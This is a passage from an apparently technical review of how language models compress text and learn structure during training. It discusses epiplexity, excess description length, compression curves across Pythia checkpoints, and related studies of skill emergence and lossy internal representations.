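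Finzi and colleagues use checkpoints from an ordinary training run as the teachers, so the teacher improves along with the student. If the student falls too far behind, they freeze the teacher until the student catches up. The length of the code is roughly the area between the teacher's and student's loss curves.

The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. It is roughly the number of bits requential coding would need if the final model were the teacher from the start, when the student is still very different from it. Using a teacher that stays only a little ahead of the student takes fewer bits in total. The two estimates correlated well across the datasets in the study, especially among datasets of the same kind, but this is not guaranteed for other data.

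Requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve method, because the teacher has to generate text throughout the run. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend the loss curve for rough rankings of datasets, especially when the log of an expensive run already exists, and requential coding when accuracy matters. The area under the loss curve and above the final loss is only a rough estimate of how many bits of structure a model contains.

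### What a power-law curve implies

The loss of a language model often falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. For a model of fixed size, the loss after u tokens is then

L(u) = A + (D₀/u)^β,

where A is the part that more data can't remove, and D₀ and β are constants fitted to the curve, with β between 0 and 1. After D tokens, the area above the final loss is

S ≈ ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du.

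The constant A has cancelled. The first term integrates to D₀^β · D^(1−β) / (1−β), and the second to D₀^β · D^(1−β). Subtracting gives

S ≈ β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

The scaling law published with Chinchilla has β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. For a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives about 62 billion nats of learned structure, or 11 gigabytes. If the model is so large that its size no longer limits the loss, the final loss is about 1.85 nats per token, and encoding the text at that loss takes another 1.85 trillion nats. Learned structure is therefore about 3% of the total.

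Doubling the data multiplies the estimated structure by 2^0.715, or about 1.64, while the unpredictable part nearly doubles. Ten trillion tokens would contain about five times as much structure as one trillion, but that structure would make up less than 2% of the total. So a model can keep learning from more data even as a growing share of its code describes detail it can't predict.

With unlimited computing power, the best number of training tokens equals the number of tokens in the dataset to be compressed. Training slightly longer lowers the loss a little, which lengthens the model's description by the drop in loss times the number of training tokens and shortens the encoded data by the same drop times the number of tokens in the dataset. These two changes cancel when the token counts are equal.

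The formula gives more structure when β is small, so that the loss keeps falling slowly instead of levelling off. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list for images of 32 by 32 pixels, a trillion tokens contain about 3.5 billion nats of structure, roughly one eighteenth of the figure for text. But the loss can also fall slowly because a model learns inefficiently, so comparing images with text assumes that researchers trained both kinds of model about equally well.

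### Simple rules that produce very different data

Cellular automata show how a single loss curve can reveal both learned structure and unpredictable detail. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from only its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and all of them take about the same small amount of space to write down.

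Finzi and colleagues started with rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained Transformers to predict the result from the starting row. They estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million tokens of results for three rules.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | As high as possible | Almost none |
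| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

A program that applied each cellular automaton rule step by step could predict every result exactly, so none of this data is random in Shannon's sense. But the trained networks could predict rule 30's output no better than coin tosses. A compression ratio would rank rule 15 first, rule 54 second and rule 30 last, but it wouldn't show that the networks had learned the most from rule 54.

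More computing power usually lets a model extract more structure, but another experiment with rule 54 showed an exception. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out 15 intermediate rows. With a small compute budget, predicting the final row directly gave the shorter code, and epiplexity grew with the budget. Above a threshold, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. That solution is short, so the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. A fall in epiplexity can therefore mean that a model has found a simpler explanation.

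Predicting data can also take more structure than generating it. In another experiment, a program generated sequences from a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols. The network received all, part or none of the table and had to predict the sequence. It could look up the visible probabilities but had to infer the hidden ones from the sequence, which the generating program never did. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was hidden, because the network then had to learn both methods.

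### Chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, encoding x and then y given x takes the same number of bits as encoding y and then x given y. This doesn't hold for an observer with limited computing power. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on games from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves before its final position, and the other listed the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of each version.

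With more compute, the version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so the models compressed it less well but learned more structure from it. With little compute, the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

The researchers then trained a 10-million-parameter model from each version on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models did about equally well at chess puzzles, which ask for the best next move. The model that had seen positions first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead in a position, and by how much. So the model trained on the higher-loss data had learned more that was useful for one of the two tasks. This fits the explanation that predicting moves from a position requires a better grasp of the board, but the comparison covers only one pair of datasets.

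### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They used requential coding and models with up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity made up a tiny fraction of the information in all three datasets. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

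They suggest that this helps explain why training on text gives models abilities that transfer to many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't. In this comparison, each token was one character of text or one pixel. In separate estimates from published scaling laws, converting images into tokens that stand for larger visual features greatly increased the images' epiplexity, so the result depends on the image format and doesn't apply to visual information in general.

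Epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about chess notation that is useless for writing code.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a similar subtraction to study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a particular task. They want to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Their measure is

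EDL = code length of the training labels on the first pass − n · L_test,

where n is the number of labels and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. If 1,000 labels took 1,500 bits on the first pass and the final model needs 0.9 bits for each new label, the excess description length is 600 bits.

Later passes through the data don't change the first term, but they lower the second if the model gets better at new examples. Using held-out examples stops memorised labels from counting as useful structure. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach. That loss is usually unknown, but developers can calculate the excess description length from a training log and a test set.

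Donoway and colleagues prove that excess description length is at least zero on average if no training step makes the model worse on new data on average. If the labels are random, it should be about zero, because new labels take as many bits to encode with the final model as the training labels took. But a network that memorises random labels may become confidently wrong about new examples, which would make the measure negative.

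The measure depends on the training method as well as the data. A high learning rate may lead to worse predictions early on and a better final model, and both would increase the excess. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate, because training methods differ in how well they extract information, and they recommend keeping the method fixed when comparing results. Keeping it fixed answers the objection that a slow learner gets credit for being slow, but only when comparing datasets or tasks. It doesn't help when comparing two training methods.

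Some of the paper's examples also show why an excess can be hard to interpret. A rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits, so a model can learn something important about rare cases while the average barely changes. If every answer starts with "The answer is", the loss falls quickly at first because the model is learning the format. Scoring only the tokens of the answer itself avoids counting this as a new ability. These examples are simplified mathematical models, and the paper doesn't test them on real language models.

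### When a complex pattern is worth learning

If a description of a pattern has a cost in bits, a learner that compresses well should pick up a complex pattern only when it has enough data to repay that cost. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests this on neural networks. For N training examples, the total cost of using a pattern is

cost of learning the pattern + N · loss per example.

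Suppose a simple pattern takes 200 bits to learn and leaves a loss of 0.6 bits per example, while a complex one takes 2,000 bits and leaves a loss of 0.3. The complex pattern takes 1,800 more bits to learn but saves 0.3 bits per example, so it gives a smaller total once there are more than 6,000 examples.

In the experiments, networks learned to classify handwritten digits as small or large. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark that could help predict the answer. To measure how hard each pattern was to learn, the researchers shuffled the other two so that they no longer helped, trained a network, and measured the area between its loss curve and its final loss. They used these measurements to predict how much data a network would need before it switched from one pattern to another.

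They then trained networks on the original images with different amounts of data. To find which pattern each network relied on, they shuffled one pattern at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy dropped. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is some of the best evidence that the area above the final loss measures something real, because the area predicted a result that they observed using a different method.

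More data didn't always make the networks more reliable. In one setup, they first relied on colour, then switched to the digit's shape when they had more examples. In another, they relied on shape first, then switched to the watermarks, which predicted the answer better in training but would fail on images from elsewhere. The networks compressed their training data better in both cases, so a better ratio doesn't show which kind of pattern a network has learned.

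The theory assumes that a network uses one pattern at a time and switches abruptly, but real networks shifted gradually and probably used a mixture in between. The method would also be hard to apply to a large language model, because language contains countless overlapping patterns and nobody could isolate each one by shuffling the rest.

### Choosing training data by epiplexity

If epiplexity measures how much a model can learn from data, developers could use it to choose training data. Finzi and colleagues looked at an existing method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favours types of text on which the loss is falling quickly. ADO was not designed to increase epiplexity, but in a run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model it chose data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and the resulting model did better on other tasks.

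Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of Finzi's co-authors, considered the link between epiplexity and performance on other tasks largely untested. For *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they trained five models with 124 million parameters, each on 15 billion tokens from a single source: scientific papers from one of two archives, GitHub code, Wikipedia or general web pages. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning, but with only five models, this is weak evidence (p = 0.05).

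They then built a method called EpiSelect. During training, it fits a power-law curve to the loss on each type of text, predicts which types would add the most epiplexity, and gives those types a larger share of the next batches. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests after training on 15 billion tokens, with three runs for each entry.

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
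|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect was practically tied with ADO for the smaller model and half a percentage point ahead for the larger one. Both methods favour text on which the model is still improving, so the small difference between them gives little evidence about whether epiplexity is the right thing to maximise.

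Su and colleagues also rewarded one language model, the writer, for producing text that increased the epiplexity of another, the learner. When they rewarded predictable text instead, 47% of the writer's four-token sequences were repeats. Rewarding only the learner's improvement on the current batch produced text close to noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems because it also measured the learner's improvement on a store of earlier text.

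The benefit for other tasks was less clear. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language tests, the original model scored 73.9 on average and the model trained on high-epiplexity text scored 76.7. But training on text from a writer that had received no reward raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain came from training on generated text in general. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and maximised a substitute for epiplexity, because the final loss is unknown until a run ends.

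### A test on 26 synthetic datasets

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) made a larger set of comparisons. They had a language model write programs that generate sequences of abstract symbols, such as nested brackets, sorted lists and cellular automata. They trained a small network with 690,000 parameters on these sequences and then on real text. The language model rewrote each program over several rounds, and they kept the versions that led the network to better predictions of the real text.

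Each program's epiplexity was estimated by training a new network on 40,000 of the program's sequences, each used only once, and measuring the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Epiplexity is in nats per token, added up over the training steps. It was compared with how well networks predicted Wikipedia articles after training on the program's sequences and then briefly on the articles. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The table covers 14 of the 26 programs and leaves out the 12 that came from searches aimed at puzzles.

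| Source of the programs | Number | Epiplexity | Final loss on the sequences | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published generators | 1 | 843 | 0.859 | 5.69 |
| Written by hand | 1 | 1,115 | 0.986 | 5.47 |
| Random changes | 3 | 1,380 | 0.974 | 5.47 |
| Language model, first attempt | 3 | 1,427 | 0.981 | 5.46 |
| Language model, after round 5 | 3 | 1,579 | 0.990 | 5.30 |
| Language model, final version | 3 | 1,505 | 0.943 | 5.28 |

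The network compressed the published generators' sequences best, yet those sequences led to the worst predictions of Wikipedia. Across all 26 programs, higher epiplexity, meaning that the network had more to learn, tended to go with lower perplexity (rank correlation −0.64). The final loss, which measures how well the network compressed the sequences at the end, was almost unrelated to perplexity (−0.08).

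Much of the correlation came from differences between broad groups of programs. Within a single search, epiplexity was a poor guide to which program was better. In all three Wikipedia searches, the final program had higher epiplexity than the first attempt, but in two of them the program from round 5 had higher epiplexity still. The final programs led to slightly lower perplexity on average, but the gap of about 0.01 was much smaller than the variation between runs. Gu, Payani and Ellis used only very small networks and did not test whether the relationship holds for larger models.

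## Measuring compression at successive checkpoints

A training log records how well a model predicted each batch when the batch arrived. Every batch contains different text, so a brief rise in the logged loss may come from a few hard documents. Scoring one fixed text with each saved checkpoint removes this variation. Researchers can also choose the text to track how the model's predictions of program code, numbers or a single fact change during training.

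### The procedure

1. Choose held-out text from several domains, such as news, code and mathematics papers, and record its length in bytes.
2. Run every checkpoint over the text and save the surprisal of each token.
3. Add up the surprisals in bits and divide by the number of bytes.
4. Plot the result against the number of tokens the model had trained on by that point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each domain and for each class of token, such as numbers, names or punctuation.

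Most developers don't publish their checkpoints, so much of the research uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten closely spaced ones up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A step covers about 2 million tokens, so the last checkpoint comes after about 300 billion tokens. Models improve fastest at the start, so it helps to plot the results with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which spreads out the early checkpoints.

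Everything except the parameters has to stay the same between checkpoints: the text, the tokenizer, the context length, the way the text is split into windows, and the numerical precision. The learning rate is harder to control because developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss by itself. A late improvement in compression may therefore partly result from this schedule.

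The last step of the procedure can reveal changes that the total conceals. Here is an invented example, with a text of a million tokens and two checkpoints:

| Class | Tokens | Earlier (bits per token) | Later (bits per token) | Change in total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 500,000 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −25,000 |
| Other words | 480,000 | 5.0 | 4.9 | −48,000 |
| Numbers | 20,000 | 5.0 | 5.5 | +10,000 |
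| Whole text | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 2.94 | −63,000 |

The text as a whole takes 2.1% fewer bits at the later checkpoint, although numbers take 10% more.

### Telling a change from noise

Neighbouring checkpoints rarely get the same score, even when the model has stopped improving. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) measures this variation, or noise, as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their mean. If the last five checkpoints score 0.702, 0.699, 0.701, 0.698 and 0.700 bits per byte, the standard deviation is 0.0016 and the noise is 0.23%. A difference of 0.1% between two of these checkpoints is therefore too small to distinguish from noise.

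Researchers trained twenty one-billion-parameter models to check whether a single run is enough to estimate how noisy a test is. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the data. Tests whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between starting values (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). A single run can therefore show which tests are noisy. But the noise between checkpoints may differ in size from the noise between runs, so comparing two training methods still requires several runs of each.

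Accuracy on benchmarks can be noisy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues recommend measures based on probabilities, such as perplexity, which tended to give more reliable comparisons. Averaging scores over several neighbouring checkpoints also helped.

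The formula works best where the loss curve is flat. If the loss is still falling, the fall itself increases the standard deviation, so a researcher should first subtract a smooth trend. The choice of test documents adds another kind of uncertainty. Because every checkpoint scores the same documents, it is best to calculate the change for each document and then average the changes. This keeps differences in difficulty between documents from obscuring a small improvement that most of them share.

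### Compression curves for the Pythia models

Delétang and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression*, a 2025 study by an independent researcher who posts as ram, extended their method to checkpoints. It used predictions from five Pythia models at five points in training to compress part of enwik8 with arithmetic coding. The sample was the first 2,048 chunks of 2,048 bytes each, or about 4.2 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The table gives compression rates, which the study calls compression ratios, in percent.

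| Parameters | Step 1,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 22.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| 160 million | 21.8 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 410 million | 22.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

At step 1,000, the largest model compressed text only slightly better than a model one-twentieth its size. The gap widened later because the small models stopped improving. After step 32,000, the 70-million-parameter model got slightly worse at compressing text. Its compression ratio also worsened on photographs, from 49.2% to 51.3%, and on recorded speech, from 43.9% to 46.6%. A small model may have to lose some accuracy on Wikipedia to fit the rest of the Pile better. Scoring held-out text from the Pile would show whether that happened here.

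The study fitted separate power laws for text, images and speech and concluded that compression of all three follows a scaling trend. Comparing only the smallest and largest models at the last step gives exponents of roughly 0.14 for text, 0.05 for images and 0.06 for speech. With an exponent of 0.14, ten times as many parameters would reduce the compression rate by a factor of about 1.4.

A simple power law describes the effect of training time less well, because it requires a constant exponent throughout the run. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the exponent for text fell from about 0.20 between steps 1,000 and 8,000 to 0.07 between steps 8,000 and 32,000, and to 0.05 between steps 32,000 and 128,000. Adding a constant for the part of the text that no amount of training can make predictable would produce this kind of flattening, but not the rise in the smallest model's curve.

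The study has other weaknesses. It uses one run per model, five checkpoints and a small sample of a single text, and it gives no estimate of noise. The Pile includes Wikipedia, so the models may have seen some of these articles. The results for images and speech don't match those of Delétang and colleagues, who used the same two collections. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model compressed images to 51.3%, almost as well as Chinchilla 70B, which is a thousand times larger and reached 48.0%. On speech, Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model reached only 38.4%, compared with 24.9% for a Chinchilla model of the same size. The two studies probably prepared the data differently, so their figures aren't comparable.

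When ram (2025) shared the results with the Hutter Prize discussion group, Mahoney noticed that larger models take longer to reach the point where further training has no effect. Mahoney connected this to a general rule that each parameter can hold about one bit, and that a model's total capacity should match the compressed size of its training data. The rule fits the order in which the models levelled off, but not the timing. The smallest model's 70 million parameters would hold about 70 million bits, and the compressed training data exceeds that within about ten steps, but the model kept improving for thousands of steps.

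### What one average hides

Suppose a held-out text has a million tokens and compresses to 3 million bits. Between two checkpoints, the model learns a fact that lowers the surprisal of 100 of those tokens from 10 bits each to 1. The compressed text shrinks by 900 bits, or 0.03%. At 4.5 bytes per token, the compression ratio rises from 12.000 to 12.004, which is too small a change to detect with noise of 0.23%.

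If a model learns a fact that reduces the encoding of 100 tokens in a million-token text from 1,000 bits to 100, it saves 900 bits. A slight improvement in predicting commas and common words that saves an average of 0.01 bits per token saves 10,000 bits, about eleven times as much. The average number of bits per token therefore weights each kind of learning by how many bits it saves in the chosen text, which may have little to do with how useful it is. A researcher who knows where the 100 tokens are can score them separately and see the 90% drop.

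In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 9,536 steps each. At step 200, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text. In some runs, the new row contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training text. In others, it contained a similar passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington. Runs with the same random seed were identical up to that step, so any later difference between them had to come from the replaced row.

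Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. Their loss was lower by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for Nicol, and the difference was in the same direction for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this difference, so measuring only the final checkpoint would have missed it. They also found no detectable difference in held-out loss between the two groups of finished models.

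### Sudden learning under a smooth curve

If a model learns thousands of things, each within a few hundred steps but at different times, the sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth, gradual decline. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these drops without choosing in advance which skills to test.

They first recorded a separate loss curve for each token and grouped tokens whose curves fell at the same time. This can fail when one token depends on several skills, because its curve then mixes several drops. So they also divided each change in loss according to how the parameters had moved. Training moves the parameters through a space with millions of dimensions, and any movement is a sum of movements along separate directions. For one example x, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

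Σ (slope of the loss on x along direction b) × (distance moved along b),

where the sum runs over the chosen directions b. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement along another raises it by 0.2, the ordinary curve shows only a fall of 0.1. Their method, POLCA, adds a correction for the curvature of the loss and chooses directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It then groups tokens by their curves along each direction.

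POLCA was tested on a Transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves matched the position of the digit in the answer fairly well but did not isolate carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. More than a third of POLCA's groups had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, while none of the groups from ordinary curves did.

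POLCA makes a new set of groups for every direction, and the 97% is the best result among all of them, so part of the improvement may come from having more sets to choose from. The choice of directions probably helped too, since an older method that tracks each parameter separately reached 79%.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with a recognisable grammatical pattern. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained phrases that rename the noun before them, and its loss along one direction fell when the loss on similar-looking items in lists rose. This experiment had no answer key like the one for carrying, and the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand. They used the method only on small models because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

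### The order in which skills appear

Another way to get more detail than the average provides is to run a set of small tests on every checkpoint. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. They wrote 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a word, converting it to uppercase or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple steps, such as turning "run" into "running" and then converting it to uppercase.

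The tests covered about 20 checkpoints from each of several models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, spanning up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models came from four families and had trained on different mixtures of text. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

Tasks appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 model pairs and a range from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about who a sentence refers to came first, followed by changing capitals, changing word endings, and translating. Tasks with several steps mostly came last. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its two parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both.

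The result depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point when a model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach a large share of its low maximum accuracy early without really being able to do the task. Tasks a model never learned all tied for last place, so the correlation partly reflects agreement about which tasks are too hard.

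A stable order would make the compression curve easier to interpret. If most models learn to translate after they learn word endings, a developer could use a short series of tests to find out which skills models usually have at a given number of bits per byte. However, the tasks measure accuracy rather than code length, and the study doesn't show how much each skill contributes to the fall in loss.

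### A skill that got worse while compression improved

A model can also get worse at a task while its compression improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied indirect object identification, a task built on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. Dahiya and Blondin compared the probabilities of the two names, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

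They also scored a fixed sample of the Pile with checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model:

| Step | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.734 |
| 2,000 | 3.140 |
| 3,000 | 2.964 |
| 5,000 | 2.801 |
| 10,000 | 2.677 |

Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the loss fell by a quarter, which raised the compression ratio by a third. Over the same period, accuracy on the name task fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and then recovered, eventually reaching nearly 100%. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs with different seeds, data orders or starting parameters, where the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%. New names and new sentences gave a similar result.

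At step 2,000, the wrong name would have taken 1.1 fewer bits to encode than the right one, on average. By the end of training, the right name took 5.5 fewer bits. The model can get worse at choosing between the names while it gets better at compressing these sentences, because accuracy compares only the two names, while code length depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next. At the low point, the model gave the right name an average probability of 1.2% and the wrong one 2.4%, both far above what a random guess among roughly 50,000 tokens would get.

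Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. A Transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. Early in training, some heads increase the probability of a name that has already appeared twice, while in the finished model another head reduces it. This head directed less than 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the repeated name at step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000.

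They tested this explanation by changing the model. Replacing the output of the copying heads with an average taken from other sentences shifted the model's preference towards the right name. Putting the finished model's parameters for the suppressing head into the checkpoint from step 2,000 had the same effect and raised accuracy to 68.7%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, although neither mechanism explains the whole result.

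The study doesn't establish why copying develops first. It may be because names often recur in ordinary text, so copying a recent name saves bits in most documents even though it gives the wrong answer here. Training reduces the average loss over all the text, so the loss on a rare kind of sentence can rise temporarily.

### Phases in the model's representations

To predict the next token, a model converts the text it has read into long lists of numbers, called representations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took the representation of the last token in each of about 10,000 texts, from which the model calculates its next prediction, and measured how many independent directions these representations spread over. They found that this number switched between rising and falling during training, while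 the loss fell almost steadily.

If pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i, the effective number of directions is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give a result of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

In Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of open models, this number first dropped sharply while the learning rate was rising and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, before shrinking again as variation became concentrated in the strongest directions. The largest OLMo 2 model in the study also showed signs of further growth and shrinkage late in training.

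During the second phase, as the representations spread out, the Pythia models' predictions came closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. This agreement peaked near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the third phase. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned short patterns first and long-range connections later, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

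The researchers reproduced the phases in a very small model where some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When either condition was missing, the last phase disappeared. The weaker directions still matter after that phase. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of a finished billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%.

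### Lossy compression inside the model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe training itself as lossy compression, which makes data smaller by permanently discarding details. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin uses the example of a phone photo that takes up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 megabytes as a JPEG, because the JPEG drops slight differences in colour that people hardly notice. On this view, a language model drops details of a text that don't help predict what follows.

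The theory behind the study is the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's representation of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average number of bits that Z reveals about X, and I(Y;Z) is the same for Y. A good representation makes

I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

small, where β sets how much a bit about the future is worth compared with a bit about the past. Such a representation keeps what is useful for prediction and little else. Conklin and colleagues measure how close a model comes to this ideal by dividing I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z), which gives 1 if every bit retained about the past is also a bit about the future.

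They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo 2, using 10,000 samples of web text. The 7-billion-parameter model's representations first gained information about the following text. Around the time the loss began to level off, they entered a longer phase, losing information about the input and moving closer to the ideal. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same course. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from the ideal.

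Li and colleagues, by contrast, found the last phase they describe even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The studies are compatible because representations can concentrate in fewer directions without losing information about the input.

The estimates in *Learning is Forgetting* are approximate. Most long passages occur only once, so the researchers couldn't measure information about whole texts and instead used single tokens and sequences of up to four tokens. They claim only that their estimates allow comparisons on the same sample, not that they measure the true amount of information. The limit they use as an ideal is also simplified and generally looser than the exact one. Researchers studying small networks had earlier questioned whether a compression phase is general or necessary for good predictions on new data. The OLMo 2 results show that a similar phase occurs in at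 least some large language models, but not that it causes them to improve.

### How the two kinds of compression fit together

A language model can compress a text losslessly, so that a recipient with the same model can restore every character from the compressed file. The model's internal representation of the text is lossy, since the original can't be reliably recovered from it. Both kinds of compression can occur at once because the file supplies whatever the model fails to predict. If a model no longer retains the exact wording of a speech, it gives each word a lower probability and the file needs more bits, but the decoder still restores the speech word for word.

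The connection can be made exact. Suppose now that Y is only the next token, and that the model computes its prediction from Z alone. The smallest average code length it can reach is the entropy of Y given Z, and

H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X) + [I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)].

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even with the full text. The bracketed term is the useful information that the representation has lost, and each lost bit adds exactly one bit to the code. For example, suppose the full text leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the next token and provides 7 bits of information about it. If the representation keeps 6.8 of those 7, the code needs at least 3.2 bits per token. Discarding irrelevant details doesn't lengthen the code. If a report would continue in the same way whether a meeting took place on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, the representation can drop the day.

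Lossy compression inside a model can therefore accompany a better lossless ratio, but neither implies the other. A model that ignored its input completely would discard the most information and compress text badly. A later checkpoint could also discard more irrelevant detail than an earlier one and still use the same number of bits per byte.

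## Memorised text and generalisation

A model can compress a text well because it has learned general regularities of language, or because it memorised that text during training. Both produce low surprisals, and the compression ratio for a given text depends only on the sum of the surprisals. If a passage takes 300 bits at one checkpoint and 200 at a later one, the model may have become better at predicting English, or it may have trained on the passage in between. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a second measurement, such as the model's compression ratio on similar text it has never seen, or the passage's code length under a model that never trained on it.

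A model that reproduces a text perfectly may not have memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the correct 31 digits. The model may have seen the answer in training, or it may be able to work it out.

Test text from Wikipedia is especially likely to have been in a model's training data, because researchers use Wikipedia both to train models and to test compression. A pretrained model may therefore have memorised much of a test file such as enwik9, and this stored text doesn't add to the compressed size if the model's own size isn't counted. A compressor that starts untrained, such as NNCP, doesn't have this advantage.

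### Text from before and after the training cutoff

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) used publication dates to separate text that could have been in a model's training data from text that could not. They collected material from January 2017 to November 2023 (83 months) and compressed it with 14 models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. The text consisted of monthly versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles, front-page BBC news, scientific papers, and new or heavily rewritten files from 75 GitHub projects. They also tried compressing images and audio, but every model made them larger.

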